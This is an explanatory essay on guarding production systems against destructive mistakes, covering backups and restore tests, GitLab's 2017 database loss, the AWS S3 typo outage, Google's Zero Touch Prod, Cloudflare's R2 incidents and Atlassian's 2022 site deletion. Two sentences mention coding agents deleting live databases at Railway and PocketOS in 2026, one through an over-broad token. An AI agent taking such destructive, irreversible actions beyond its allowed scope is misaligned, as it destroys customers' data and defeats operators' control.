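An article in ACM Queue, a magazine for software engineers, advises isolating copies in different "failure domains" and auditing them often. A failure domain is everything that one fault can bring down. The credential is usually the most important boundary for protection against operators and intruders. Whoever runs production should not hold a password that can delete the backups, and the job that makes the backups should be able to add new ones but not erase old ones. Railway had stored its customers' backups with the originals, which mattered when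 a coding agent deleted a live database there in 2026.

Write-once storage goes further, because nobody can change or erase what is on it, whatever password they have. NIST's examples include certain discs and specialised drives. It points out that these can still burn or break, so they need to be stored safely. They are also awkward for personal data that a company may later have to erase. NIST also recommends keeping some systems completely disconnected from the business network and keeping the credentials for cloud providers offline, on paper if necessary. If a company's only copy of the backup password is on the server it has just lost, it can't use the backup.

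Keeping backups on a different kind of storage also protects against faults in the storage itself. Google keeps copies of Gmail on magnetic tape because a bug in the software that runs disks is unlikely to affect tape drives. In February 2011, Gmail lost a significant amount of users' mail, and its internal safeguards could not repair the loss. Google restored the mail from tape, recovering more than 99% of the data sooner than it had estimated. It could make that estimate because its staff had rehearsed such restores many times.

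### Restore tests and somebody to own them

A figure like 10% could result from broken backups going unnoticed. Suppose a backup job breaks once a year, at a random moment, however often the company tests it, and nobody notices until the next test. If the company tests once a year, the backup is broken for half the year on average. With monthly tests it is broken for about 15 days, or 4% of the year, and with daily tests for about half a day, or 0.1%.

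The test has to be a real restore since, according to Google's chapter, only recovering the data proves that a company can do it. Google recommends automating these tests and running them continuously, because people soon stop doing a tedious manual exercise properly.

It also recommends an alarm that goes off when the recovery process fails to report success. GitLab's alarm instead sent a message only after a failure, so it depended on the mail server to report a failed backup. If the backup job had been required to report success every morning, the first missing report would have alerted somebody to a problem, whether the fault was in the job, the email or the server.

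Restore tests carry their own risk. In 2019, a rehearsal at the University of Cambridge overwrote the live service. Staff did not realise for about an hour that a later backup existed, and by then the restored database had begun to accumulate new changes. Similarly, the engineer at GitLab could not work out during the emergency where the company stored its regular backups.

This is one reason to give backups a named owner. Google describes backups as a job that people habitually neglect, delegate and postpone, because it takes constant effort and shows no benefit until something goes wrong. An owner should know where the copies are, when somebody last restored one and how long it took. GitLab's list of repairs included appointing an owner for "data durability". The company also set up a public page showing the state of its backups. When the post-mortem appeared, the latest export was three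 days old because GitLab was still rebuilding its secondaries, but unlike in January, anyone could see the gap on that page.

Under its current rules, GitLab automatically restores its main database to a chosen point in time every day and runs queries on the result. It restores into a new, separate system, which guards against an accident like Cambridge's. Every hour it does the same with a randomly chosen snapshot of customers' code. Every three months staff rehearse disaster recovery and measure the recovery point and recovery time they achieve.

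### Should GitLab have blocked the command?

GitLab decided to focus on recovering from disasters and on making it more obvious which server an engineer was using, rather than on stopping engineers from running particular commands. It reasoned that a safer delete command would protect only against accidental use of that command, not against disk corruption or the many other ways of losing data.

It made sense for GitLab to repair its recovery procedures first, because they were so poor that almost any accident could have caused a similar loss. A ban on emptying the data directory would have been impractical, since that was the correct step on the secondary. Google's study of its own losses also suggests that a company which only restricts what operators type will miss the most common causes.

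A later accident gives the choice some support. On 30 November 2022, all of GitLab.com went down because Consul, a program its database clusters depended on, had disappeared from production. According to GitLab's *Incident review for 2022-11-30*, engineers put Consul back and the databases recovered, although the tools still required some manual work.

But GitLab overlooked an option between banning a command and allowing it everywhere. Riggs pointed out that companies normally manage replication with scripts, and that a script could check whether it was running on a secondary before it deleted anything. Such a check would have caught this error without blocking any legitimate repair, and it would have taken little work to add. GitLab admitted in its post-mortem that rebuilding a secondary was manual and poorly documented, so the engineer had no such script. With one, he would have needed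 a reason to type the command himself, though he might still have done so in frustration.

GitLab also changed its command prompt to show more clearly which server an engineer is on. This was a good idea, and overdue for two servers whose names differed by one digit. It resembles Chapanis's remedy for the identical cockpit switches. But it is a weaker safeguard than a check in a script, because it relies on a tired person reading the prompt, while the check works even when no one is paying attention.

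Point-in-time recovery might have cut GitLab's data loss from six hours to seconds, but engineers would still have had to move 300 GB while customers waited. Switching to a healthy secondary database would have been much faster, and GitLab started work on running several. With more than one secondary, the company can rebuild one and still have at least two up-to-date copies of the data.

Surprisingly, none of the listed repairs concerns long shifts or handing a problem to somebody fresher. InfoQ's *Fatigue, Spam, and Lack of Backups Take down GitLab.com* puts fatigue first in its headline, and GitLab's own notes record the late hour and the engineer's growing frustration. There was somebody else to take over, because the engineer was not the person on call that night. GitLab's chief executive, Sid Sijbrandij, mentioned this in an interview with Increment, a magazine about running software.

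Sijbrandij also said that as soon as the engineer realised his error, he told his colleagues in the company chat that he had made a big mistake, several minutes before the automatic alarms went off. The engineer even put his full name in the public notes, and removed it only after Sijbrandij recommended it.

GitLab did not punish the engineer. He had qualified for promotion to senior developer shortly before the outage, and in March GitLab (2017) announced that the promotion had gone ahead. His manager's reasons included his work on automation that detects when a database change will require downtime, so that this doesn't depend on human judgment. Firing him would have removed the person who knew about the 17:20 snapshot and would not have fixed the backups.

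## Amazon S3 and Google: limiting what one command or one person can do

After its outage, GitLab focused mostly on recovery and decided not to restrict the commands its engineers could type. Four weeks after that outage, on 28 February 2017, a typing error caused an accident at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. AWS then changed the tool involved so that the same error could no longer do the same damage.

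The accident hit S3, the storage service where GitLab had meant to send its backups. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption*, S3's billing system was running slowly that morning and staff were looking for the cause. At 9:37 Pacific time, an engineer ran a command to take a small number of servers out of service. The engineer was authorised and was following an established playbook, but entered one input incorrectly. The command removed many more servers than intended, including some that supported two other parts of S3.

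One of these was the index, which records the location of every object in the region. S3 needs it to read, write, list or delete anything. The other was the placement subsystem, which finds space for new objects. Both lost so much capacity that AWS had to restart them completely, and S3 did not work in Northern Virginia until the restarts were finished. Other Amazon services that depended on S3 also failed, as did workplace products such as Slack and Trello.

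Operators make typos every day, but the one behind Amazon's 2017 cloud outage mattered because the tool acted on it in full. *Here's Why Amazon's Cloud Suffered a Meltdown This Week* (King, 2017), published in Fortune, says that bringing down the internet takes only a typo, which is true but incomplete.

### Why the restart took more than four hours

AWS designs S3 to keep running when it loses a significant number of servers, and staff routinely remove and replace servers. They had far less practice at starting the index from nothing. AWS had not completely restarted either subsystem in its larger regions for many years, and S3 had grown enormously since then. Staff also had to check that the index was intact before relying on it, because errors in the index could have turned an interruption into a loss of data.

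The two restarts also had to happen in sequence, because the placement subsystem needs a working index. Customers could begin to read, list and delete objects again at 12:26, and the index had fully recovered by 1:18. The placement subsystem recovered at 1:54, which let customers store new objects again. The outage lasted four hours and 17 minutes.

Nobody had realised how slow the recovery procedure had become because, as with GitLab's backups, nobody had needed it. AWS was already working on a remedy, dividing its services into small partitions called cells. A fault in one cell affects only its customers, and engineers can rehearse restarting a cell because it is small. AWS had planned to divide the index into smaller partitions later that year, but now started immediately.

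For the first two hours, AWS could not update its public status page because the program used to edit it depended on S3, so staff posted on Twitter instead. AWS has since changed the program to run in several regions.

### A speed limit and a floor

AWS concluded that "the tool used allowed too much capacity to be removed too quickly". It changed the tool to remove servers more slowly and to block any removal that would take a subsystem below its minimum required capacity.

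Neither change requires the tool to recognise a typo. Software cannot tell how many servers an engineer had in mind, but it can compare the number that would be left with the number the subsystem needs. With both limits in place, the damage from one command is

*servers lost = the smaller of (removal rate × time until somebody stops it) and (capacity − floor)*

As an invented example, suppose a subsystem has 1,000 servers and needs 700 to work, and an engineer who means to remove 10 types 900. Without limits, the subsystem loses 900 servers and fails. If the tool won't leave fewer than 700 servers running, the subsystem loses at most 300 and keeps working. If the tool also removes only 10 servers a minute, and somebody notices and stops it after five minutes, the subsystem loses 50.

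The speed limit only helps if somebody is watching, but the floor works even when nobody is. The speed limit also gives people time to step in if the floor is out of date. If somebody had set the floor at 400 when the subsystem was smaller, the tool would let the count fall below the 700 servers the subsystem now needs. At 10 servers a minute, that would take half an hour, which is probably long enough for somebody to respond to an alarm.

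A floor on the number of servers left running suits interchangeable machines. For data, the equivalent rule would be that no command may delete the last complete copy. At GitLab, that rule would have let the engineer empty the secondary database but stopped him from then emptying the primary.

The limit can also fail. Facebook (2021) reports that on 4 October 2021 an engineer doing routine maintenance ran a command to assess the capacity of the network connecting the company's data centres. The command disconnected all of them. Facebook's tool for auditing such commands should have stopped it, but a bug in the tool let it through. A check like this seldom has anything to stop, so staff may not learn that it is broken until they need it. They should test it with commands that it ought to block.

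AWS said in 2017 that it was auditing its other tools for similar safeguards, and eight years later it was still finding places that needed them. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes another outage in the same region, which lasted about fourteen and a half hours on 19 and 20 October 2025. InfoQ (2025) reports that the planned repairs included a "velocity control mechanism" to limit how much capacity a load balancer, which spreads traffic across servers, can automatically remove when servers fail their health checks. AWS planned to limit this software in the same way it had limited an engineer's command in 2017.

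### Google's rule for changing production

AWS repaired one tool and then looked for others like it. Google set out to control every change to production with a single rule, called Zero Touch Prod or Zero Touch Production. Each change must come from automation, pass a software check before it runs, or go through an emergency route that leaves a record for auditors. Google's book *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* describes the system in a case study.

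Two engineers who worked on it, Czapiński and Wolafka (2019), explained the reasons in a conference presentation, *Zero Touch Prod*. Their first example is an engineer who means to shut down a service in a cluster (a group of machines) with no customer traffic but shuts it down in a busy one instead, perhaps by mistyping the cluster's name, pasting the wrong command or typing in the wrong window. In another example, a hastily written script for deleting old data runs on every machine because of a mistake with a wildcard, a symbol that matches many names at once.

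They also give a calculation. A team that looks after one service around the clock needs about 14 engineers. If each has a 0.1% chance of causing a major outage by mistake, the chance of at least one outage is under 1.4%. A company with 100 such services has 1,400 engineers, and its chance is

*1 − 0.999^1400 ≈ 75%*

The 0.1% has no stated period and seems to have been chosen for illustration. But a small risk per engineer explains why a small company can give everyone full access for years without trouble, and why doing so becomes dangerous as the company grows. If checks stopped nine in ten of these mistakes, the chance of at least one getting through among 1,400 engineers would fall to about 13%.

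### One risky command, step by step

For commands that people still need to issue themselves, Google uses a proxy, a program that runs the command on their behalf. Google's published example is a command to stop a job on Borg, the system that runs programs across its machines. An engineer might mean to stop a job in an idle cluster but type the name of a busy one.

1. The engineer sends the command to the proxy. Sending it straight to the server would not work, because the server accepts administrative commands only from the proxy, except in emergencies.
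2. The proxy establishes who the engineer is and checks that they belong to the group of administrators.
3. The proxy applies the policy for this tool. In Google's example, administrators may run the Borg tool with any parameters, as long as a lead administrator approves.
4. A separate safety check looks at the state of production. One of Google's checks prevents anyone from stopping a service that is still set up to receive customer traffic, so it would block this command.
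5. A rate limit restricts how much can change at once. If the command had been to restart a thousand servers, they would restart gradually.
6. The proxy notifies the people who can approve the command and waits until one of them has reviewed it.
7. The proxy runs the command and sends the result back to the engineer.
8. Throughout, the proxy logs the request and every check, so that a reviewer can later find out who did what, and when.

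The safety check and the rate limit come from Google's descriptions of the wider system. The published example has only the identity check, the policy, the approval, the execution and the log. It would be much weaker against this slip, because the engineer is an administrator and the policy accepts any parameters, so only the approver could catch the wrong cluster name. The approver would see the same text the engineer typed, and a name with one wrong letter looks much like the right one.

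A dry run, which Google's example does not include, would help here. The tool would list everything the command would stop, without stopping it, and the approver would see a busy service on the list. Another remedy is to offer narrower commands. In *Design for Least Privilege*, another chapter of Google's book, Barrett, Joyner and colleagues point out that approvers can be much more confident about what they are authorising when the command can do only one small thing.

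Google acknowledges that the proxy costs money to maintain, that its policies can contain errors, and that an attacker might try to take it over. To limit the danger of a takeover, the proxy runs each command with the permissions of the person who sent it, so it has no broad permissions of its own. Google runs several copies of the proxy because engineers can't do their work if it breaks down.

### The estimate of 13%

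Google estimates that Zero Touch Prod could have prevented or mitigated about 13% of the company's outages. To get this figure, staff wrote criteria for deciding which outages the system could have affected, applied them to a sample of post-mortems, and extrapolated to the rest.

It is not entirely clear which outages the 13% is a percentage of. Google's book refers to all the outages that Google evaluated, whereas Czapiński and Wolafka's slides refer to all outages "in scope". If the criteria for inclusion excluded some outages, the share of all outages would be below 13%. Google hasn't published the sample size or the criteria, and "mitigated" could mean anything from a slightly shorter outage to one that customers never noticed.

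The larger problem is that somebody had to judge whether a system that did not yet exist would have stopped each past outage. Reviewers who know how an accident happened can easily imagine a check that would have caught it, but such a check can fail, as Facebook's did. Comparing outage rates before and after teams adopted the system would be better evidence, but Google has not published that comparison. Czapiński and Wolafka do say that the estimated savings were significantly higher than the investment, without giving either figure.

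Even so, 13% is believable, partly because it leaves most outages to other causes, which fits Google's finding that software bugs caused its most common data losses. But the figure covers outages in general, and the share could be quite different for permanent data losses, which are much rarer.

### What each control stops and what it lets through

The controls in Google's design are common elsewhere, and a company can adopt them separately. Each leaves a gap that another has to cover.

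| Control | Error it stops | Error it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Role-based permissions | A command outside the operator's job | A wrong command that is part of the job |
| Temporary access | A slip when the operator has no work to do on production | A slip during the work itself |
| Separate environments | A test that would change live data | A command aimed at the wrong environment, by someone with access to both |
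| Two-person approval | An error that a second person can see | A false belief that both people share, or a request that nobody reads |
| Rate limit and floor | A command that affects far too much | A small command that destroys something irreplaceable |
| Emergency access | A lockout that would keep staff from making a repair | Almost any error made while it is in use |

With role-based permissions, a company attaches permissions to a job, such as database administrator or customer support, rather than to each person. Barrett and colleagues suggest first sorting data and actions by the harm they could do, since administrative commands that delete data need stricter control than commands that only read it. They also recommend testing roles like software, by attempting both actions that a role should allow and actions that it should block. Even a perfectly designed role would not have prevented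 the S3 outage, because removing servers was part of the engineer's job.

People also tend to accumulate permissions, because they keep their old ones when they change teams and nobody has an easy way to update them. *Zero Trust, Least Privilege, and Just-in-Time Access* (2025) attributes standing privileges, the permissions that people hold all the time, to this difficulty. The tokens that programs use can be neglected in the same way, and in 2026 an over-broad token let a coding agent delete a live database at PocketOS.

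Google Cloud's *How Google protects its production services* (2024) describes replacing standing privileges with temporary access. Engineers are eligible for a powerful role but don't hold it by default. When they need it, they request it and give a reason, and if a colleague approves, they hold it for a limited time, typically less than a day. An engineer who needs the role for four hours a week would hold it for about 2% of the week, so a thief with the engineer's password would have little time to use the role.

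The protection against slips is weaker, because people make many of their slips while doing work that requires access. The GitLab engineer had a good reason to be on the database servers that night and would surely have got permission. CERT NZ's *Enforcing the principle of least privilege*, guidance from the New Zealand government, recommends a simpler version of the same idea, in which administrators have a separate account for administrative work and use it only when they need it. This stops a dangerous command typed during ordinary work, but not one typed in the administrative account.

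### Two accidents at Cloudflare

Separate environments would have saved the new developer in the Reddit story if each had its own credentials. Two accidents in early 2025 show the risks that remain even with this separation. Both happened at Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites, and affected R2, its equivalent of S3.

On 6 February, an employee was handling a report of a phishing site stored on R2. They disabled the R2 Gateway, through which every customer's requests pass, instead of just that site, and R2 was down for 59 minutes. Cloudflare explains that its teams had separate accounts for development, staging and production to limit the damage from any change. But nobody had configured the abuse-report system to recognise the company's own accounts, so it treated Cloudflare's production service like any customer's site.

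Six weeks later, on 21 March, R2 engineers were replacing the credentials that the Gateway used to reach the stored data. The procedure was to create new credentials, give them to production, and delete the old ones. Jones explains in *Cloudflare incident on March 21, 2025* that the engineers left out the command parameter that named the environment, so the tool used its default, which was not production. When they deleted the old credentials, production could no longer reach the data. For 67 minutes customers could not store anything, and about 35% of attempts to read data failed. While trying to fix this, the engineers left out the same parameter again.

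The separation worked in one sense, because the command changed only the environment it reached. The damage occurred because production didn't get something it needed. The tool's default contributed to this. Defaulting to an environment other than production is usually safe, but here it would have been better for the tool to stop and require the engineers to name the environment.

A blank field had led to the deletion of UniSuper's systems in much the same way the year before. iTnews' *UniSuper's Google cloud deletion traced to "blank parameter" in setup* quotes Google's statement that its operators had "followed internal control protocols". They were following the company's instructions, like the Amazon engineer with the playbook. A tool can at least require a value wherever the default could eventually cause a deletion.

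Cloudflare responded to both accidents by building limits into its tools. It blocked the abuse system from disabling services in Cloudflare's own accounts, and it moved credential replacement to a release tool that enforces the choice of environment. It also began allowing only a smaller group of senior staff to take the most drastic actions in response to abuse reports, and requiring a second person to approve unusual ones. Cloudflare said its aim in February was to no longer have to rely on training or process.

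R2 lost no stored data in either accident, but in February Cloudflare lost some of the activity logs it was due to deliver to customers.

### Approval without reading

A second person can catch a slip because they haven't spent the last hour typing the same commands. But they have to read the request, understand it and feel able to refuse. Barrett and colleagues warn that an approval system has little value if people can't refuse, and that an engineer may not be comfortable rejecting a suspicious request from a manager, a senior colleague or somebody standing over their desk.

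They suggest letting approvers refer a doubtful approval to a security team afterwards, and having someone independent audit some approvals. Both may help with pressure to approve, but boredom is harder to deal with. If a team sends 100 requests each working day and one in 5,000 contains a dangerous error, the approvers will see a dangerous request about once every ten weeks, among thousands of harmless ones. Most people would stop reading carefully well before then.

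Review can also miss mistakes. In 2022 Atlassian deleted hundreds of customers' sites with a script that a colleague had reviewed. Before its March accident, Cloudflare already had an implicit standard that at least two people check each change, though Jones does not say whether a second person checked the change that caused it. Cloudflare then made the rule explicit. It also requires staff to confirm in the logs that the new credential is in use before they delete the old one. The log check is probably the better safeguard, because it does not depend on what either person believes.

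### When the controls get in the way of a repair

Access controls cause the most trouble during an emergency. Cloudflare's network failed for about two hours and ten minutes on 18 November 2025, and again for 25 minutes on 5 December, affecting 28% of the applications behind it. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) reports that both outages lasted longer because the company's own security systems kept staff from the tools they needed. Some of those tools had also stopped working because they depended on the failed network.

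The same thing had happened in February, when the tool for switching R2 back on relied on R2. Staff had to find another team with deeper access, and 23 minutes passed between the first attempt to restore the service and the redeployment that brought it back. The same kind of dependency kept AWS from editing its status page in 2017. Anyone who requires a check before every repair therefore needs to know what that check depends on.

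The usual answer is emergency access, which engineers call "break-glass" access and which lets a few people bypass the normal controls. Barrett and colleagues recommend monitoring every use, testing the access regularly and restricting it to the staff who keep services running. At Google, staff can bypass the network controls in an emergency only from specific rooms with extra physical security.

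Emergency access removes protection when people are tired, hurried and dealing with an unfamiliar problem. Google therefore requires a colleague's approval even for emergency access to its most critical services. The exception is a lockout, when the approval system itself might be unreachable. For that case, Google keeps special keys offline on tamper-resistant hardware and records everything people do with them.

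People may also start using the emergency route for everyday work because it is quicker. At Google, a team might review the past week's uses at its regular meeting. Colleagues can tell whether a use was justified, and people are less likely to use the route casually if they know they will be asked about it. Frequent use for the same job usually means that the job needs a proper tool. Barrett and colleagues similarly say that if a company does not give people a good place to test, they will test in production and get round the controls.

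Cloudflare widened its emergency access. Previously only a handful of people had it, and they could reach few tools. According to Cloudflare, by May 2026 it had set up backup ways of authorising staff for 18 key services, and more than 200 people practised using them on 7 April. More people can now bypass the normal controls, so the risk of misuse has probably risen. After two outages in three weeks, Cloudflare evidently thought wider access was worth that risk.

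Cloudflare also reduced the need for emergency repairs. Until then, a configuration change reached 90% of its servers within seconds, and a faulty change had caused each of the two outages. Most such changes now go out gradually, while software monitors the results and reverses the change if they show a problem. For one major system, changes go first to customers on the free service, so a fault should affect only a small percentage of them. Cloudflare says this work would have prevented both outages, but that claim has the same weakness as Google's 13%, because it is the company's own judgement about accidents it has already studied.

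### Keeping friction for what nobody can undo

A company can answer complaints about delay by requiring a second person's approval only for actions that nobody can undo. Most commands do not need it. If an engineer restarts the wrong server, they can usually fix the problem in minutes, and making everyone wait for approval would do more harm than the occasional mistake. Deleting the only copy of a customer's data is different because nobody can recover it.

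Google's proxies already work roughly this way. A command that lists how much computing power a service is using runs immediately, while a command that deletes files can require approval. This also makes reviews more careful, because if only two of the team's 100 daily requests need a second person's approval, that person has time to read both properly.

The S3 outage complicates this rule because removing servers is reversible, yet AWS took more than four hours to reverse it, and many other companies could not work in the meantime. Requiring approval for every server removal would have been a poor solution because AWS removes servers so often. The speed limit and the floor were better because they hardly affect the operator when the command is correct. Automatic limits can cover both reversible and permanent commands. Human approval takes more effort and becomes less effective the more often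 it is used, so it is best kept for permanent commands.

The same command can also be harmless or disastrous depending on what else has happened. Emptying a data directory at GitLab was harmless as long as another server had the data, and deleting the old credentials at Cloudflare would have been harmless if production had received the new ones. A list of dangerous commands would either include both and delay much routine work, or leave both out. A tool can allow routine deletions and block dangerous ones if it checks the relevant fact just before deleting anything, such as whether another complete copy exists or which credential production is using.

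Emergencies are the hardest case, since engineers sometimes have to delete things to repair them. Even then, few deletions are as urgent as they seem. GitLab's site was slow but still running when the engineer emptied the primary database, and waiting five minutes for a colleague to check the command would have done little harm. The colleague might still have missed that the server's name had a 1 where it should have had a 2.

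## Atlassian, 2022: a reviewed script deletes customers' sites

In April 2022 the Australian software company Atlassian took most of the usual precautions before running a deletion script. Colleagues reviewed it, engineers tested it in staging, and the first production run covered only 30 sites and went well. The next run deleted 883 sites belonging to 775 customers.

Companies organise their work with Atlassian's products, such as the task tracker Jira and the wiki Confluence. A site holds a customer's products, along with their data, users and settings. Atlassian (2022) explained in its post-incident review that it had built the features of an app called Insight into one of its main products and wanted to remove the old standalone version. One team requested the removal and another carried it out. For the second run of the deletion script, the requesting team supplied the identifiers of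 whole sites instead of those of the Insight apps on them.

The script ran from 07:38 to 08:01 UTC on 5 April, deleting about 38 sites a minute. At that rate, it would have deleted roughly 300 sites by 07:46, when the first customer complained. Atlassian's monitoring raised no alarm because the script used the standard deletion workflow. Staff connected the complaint with the script at 08:53, almost an hour after the last deletion.

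A speed limit like the one AWS introduced after the S3 outage would have helped only if it were very low. At ten sites an hour, the script would have deleted about a dozen by 08:53. With fewer customers affected, though, the first complaint would probably have come later.

Atlassian first estimated that about 400 customers had lost access, partly because many of the sites were inactive, free or small. During the outage, the writer Gergely Orosz estimated that 50,000 to 400,000 users were affected, according to Slashdot's *Inside the Longest Atlassian Outage of All Time*.

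### What the reviewers checked

The reviewers checked which endpoint (the address where a service accepts a given request) the script called and how it made the call, and both were correct. They did not check what the identifiers referred to, and evidently assumed that the list contained apps.

Atlassian's deletion interface handled both apps and sites. A request to remove an old app differed from a request to remove everything a customer had only in the identifier, so nothing in the call itself would have alerted anyone to the mistake.

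The staging test could not reveal the error either, because the identifiers did not exist in staging. The trial on 30 production sites was better evidence, but it used correct identifiers from before the misunderstanding. In terms of Reason's Swiss cheese model, the review, the staging test and the trial all had a hole in the same place, because they checked the script but not the new list of identifiers.

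Atlassian's chief technology officer, Sri Viswanath, blamed a "faulty script". In a forum thread started by Stephen Deasy (2022), Atlassian's head of engineering, a customer named Shane Doerksen objected that the script had followed its instructions exactly and that nobody had verified the action. He also asked why Atlassian had not tried the script outside production first. Atlassian had done so, which is more worrying than if it had skipped that step.

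Looking up a single identifier would have exposed this mistake, because every entry was wrong. A list with only a few wrong entries is harder to check by hand. If a tenth of the entries are wrong, a reviewer who looks up 20 at random has a good chance of finding at least one:

*1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 88%*

If only one entry in a hundred is wrong, the chance falls to 18%. Software can look up every entry, which leaves the reviewer free to ask whether the deletion needs to be permanent.

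One accident can't show how useful peer review is in general, because the accidents that reviewers prevent are seldom reported publicly. Atlassian's reviewers followed the company's standard process, and the fault was in what that process required them to examine. Atlassian went further in its incident review, writing that "people don't cause incidents". That overstates the case, since people did supply the wrong list, but requiring the next team to be more careful with lists would have been a weak remedy.

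### Why the interface did not object

The interface deleted whatever the identifier referred to. *The Story of Atlassians 13 Day Outage* (2023), a blog post, describes it as "Whatever you gave it, it executed." Convenience is a likely reason for the design, since one service that can delete anything is less work to maintain than several. Its developers may also have expected only other Atlassian programs to call it.

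Atlassian's review lists the lack of a warning as one of two main problems. A warning would have helped only if the script stopped when it received one, because nobody reads each reply while a script works through hundreds of requests. Requiring each request to specify whether it was deleting an app or a site would have been safer. A request to delete an app would then have failed if the identifier belonged to a site, and the script could have stopped at the first entry before deleting anything. Least privilege would also have worked, because a script for removing one old app did not need permission to delete a site.

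The script also ran in the wrong mode. TechRadar (2022) quotes Viswanath's explanation that it could either mark data for deletion, its everyday mode, or delete data permanently, as legal compliance sometimes required. Permanent deletion with the correct list would have removed apps that Atlassian wanted to remove anyway. If the script hadused the wrong list in its everyday mode, customers would have lost access to their sites, but the sites would have been recoverable.

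### Soft delete, step by step

That everyday mode is a form of soft delete, which normally has four steps:

1. **Mark.** The system records that somebody has asked for the deletion and when it is due. It erases nothing yet.
2. **Hide.** Users can no longer open the data, so anyone who still needs it has a reason to complain.
3. **Wait.** The data stays where it was for a fixed period.
4. **Purge.** When the period ends, an automatic job erases the data for good.

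Until the purge, staff can undo the deletion by removing the mark. This is much quicker than restoring a backup because the data has not moved and its identifiers have not changed. But according to Atlassian's *Can I restore an organization?*, a restored organisation returns to the state it was in when it was deleted, so anything an administrator removed beforehand stays lost.

On a busy site, somebody may notice a deletion within minutes, as happened in April 2022. An owner who opens a site only once every 30 days has a 14/30 chance, about 47%, of doing so during a 14-day wait. A shorter wait, like the 48-hour delay at the hosting company Railway, could run out over a weekend. Notices help with neglected data, and Atlassian's *Delete a managed account* describes a reminder email ten days into the 14-day wait for user accounts.

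### Who may shorten the wait

Some customers want their data deleted immediately. A request in Atlassian's public issue tracker, *Ability to Self-Serve Expedited Delete of Non-Enterprise Cloud Sites*, says that cancelling and deleting a site leaves it suspended or even still accessible. Atlassian's *Learn about security solutions and standards* says customers can ask for immediate deletion.

Customers can also skip the wait themselves for some products. In Atlassian's instructions for resetting a product, the customer types DELETE and presses a red button marked "Delete immediately". Typing a word protects against a stray click, but it does little to help someone who has opened the wrong product, because the word is the same for every product. Requiring the customer to type the names of the product and site would make that mistake easier to catch.

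A company can't abolish permanent deletion, because privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation give people a right to have personal data erased in many circumstances. Backups complicate erasure. Atlassian kept its backups for 30 days and made them immutable, so the script couldn't alter them. But a backup taken on the last day of a 14-day wait still contains the hidden data, so a copy can survive for up to 44 days after the request. A company that restores an old backup also has to repeat every erasure it has carried out since that backup was taken.

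Some systems store backups as part of the resource they protect and delete both together. In these systems, soft delete has to keep the backups for as long as it keeps the original. Otherwise an undo could restore the live data without its earlier copies, and a database that was already damaged when somebody deleted it would come back damaged.

A reasonable compromise is to keep the two kinds of deletion in separate tools. Everyday scripts could only mark data for deletion, while permanent deletion before the waiting period ends would need a different credential, a recorded reason and a second person's approval. Permanent deletion could also have a low cap, since erasure requests usually concern one person or one customer. A request to erase 883 sites at once should then be blocked. Atlassian's script offered both kinds of deletion as a setting, so soft deletion was available but not enforced.

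### Good backups and a two-week outage

Unlike GitLab in 2017, Atlassian had working backups that it regularly tested. It could restore any of its databases to any moment in the previous 30 days, and it chose a point five minutes before the deletions. According to the company, no customer lost more than five minutes of data in the end. Staff had mistakenly restored some databases for 57 customers to an earlier point, but they later recovered the missing data and were helping those customers apply it.

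Even so, some customers waited up to 14 days for their sites to be restored. Atlassian had prepared for the loss of a data centre and could switch to another automatically, usually in one or two minutes. It could also rebuild every customer's data in a new environment, or restore a single site that a customer had deleted by accident. But it had no automated way to restore hundreds of sites to a system that other customers were still using.

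Recovery was difficult because each shared database held many customers' data. Restoring a whole database to its state at 07:33 that morning would have recovered the deleted sites but erased everything the other customers had done since. More than 99% of Atlassian's customers were still working. Engineers therefore had to extract the affected customers' data from the backups manually, as Viswanath explained in iTnews' *Atlassian blames outage on miscommunication and "faulty script"*.

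Each site's data was also spread over many services, which separately stored its users, permissions, attachments, settings and third-party apps. Staff had to make all of these match again. At first, Atlassian replaced each deleted site with a new one, which had a new identifier. But many records contained the old identifier, so staff had to change those records and coordinate with the companies that made the apps. Atlassian calculated that restoring every customer this way would take three weeks.

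On 9 April engineers proposed re-creating the deleted records with their old identifiers instead. This removed more than half the steps, but they had to rewrite much of their automation and test the new method while the old one was still running.

| | New site for each customer | Old site re-created |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | About 70, mostly one after another | Over 30, mostly in parallel |
| Time | About 48 hours per batch | About 12 hours per site |
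| Sites restored | 112 | 771 |
| Share of affected users | 53% | About 47% |
| Dates | 5–14 April | 14–17 April |

Checking the results also took time. On 12 April Atlassian was restoring customers in batches of 60, and each customer's restoration took four to five days. Restoring the 883 sites in 15 consecutive batches would have taken at least two months. Atlassian ran batches in parallel, automated some of the checks and assigned more than 450 support engineers to the rest. Deasy reported that 49% of affected users had their service back on 13 April, 78% on 15 April and 99% on 16 April. The last customers had service again by 18 April.

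The script had also deleted the contact details of the sites' administrators, so Atlassian could not immediately reach many of the people affected. Those customers could not easily reach Atlassian either, because its support form required the address of a working site. An independent backup of the contact list, which is small, would have let Atlassian contact them several days sooner.

### What Atlassian changed

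Atlassian immediately blocked bulk deletion of sites. It promised to soft-delete all customer data before removing it permanently, and to test how to reverse each soft deletion before running that deletion in production. New deletion procedures would start with Atlassian's own sites and expand gradually to customers' sites. This staged approach would have helped in April only if each stage had drawn its identifiers from the same source.

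In a progress report that August, Atlassian (2022) said that it had reduced the number of services able to delete sites and products and had made customers' contact details recoverable. It planned to simulate a restoration on the scale of the April accident in the last quarter of the year. In November, Atlassian (2022) reported that teams had talked through disaster scenarios in a tabletop exercise, but would not do the hands-on restoration, using fake sites, until the next quarter. It also announced that it would suspend any site for 14 days before automatically deleting it, and that the site's administrators could ask for it back during that time.

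Atlassian now gives customers of several products 14 days to reactivate a deleted product with its data, unless they chose immediate deletion. *Reset and delete all data from your cloud site*, updated in July 2026, describes the steps.

It is harder to judge whether Atlassian could now restore hundreds of sites quickly. Its current resilience page sets a recovery time of six hours and a recovery point of one hour, and describes several kinds of rehearsal, but gives no duration for any of them. Atlassian also states there that it does not use its backups to reverse customers' own deletions, although in 2022 it said it regularly did. It advises customers to make their own backups, which may be the only recourse for someone who deletes the wrong site and notices after the waiting period has ended.

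## Danish air traffic control: reporting mistakes without punishment

GitLab, Amazon and Atlassian could repair their systems because they found out exactly what their staff had done. But fear of punishment keeps many mistakes from being reported, and report counts from Danish aviation give some idea of how many. In 2001 Denmark began protecting pilots and air traffic controllers who reported their own mistakes, and both the controllers' employer and the aviation authority counted the reports.

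### Why controllers kept quiet

Controllers keep aircraft a minimum distance apart, and they call it a loss of separation when two come closer than that. Danish controllers already had to report these incidents before 2001, but a report could lead to a fine or a suspended licence, and prosecutors had taken some controllers to court.

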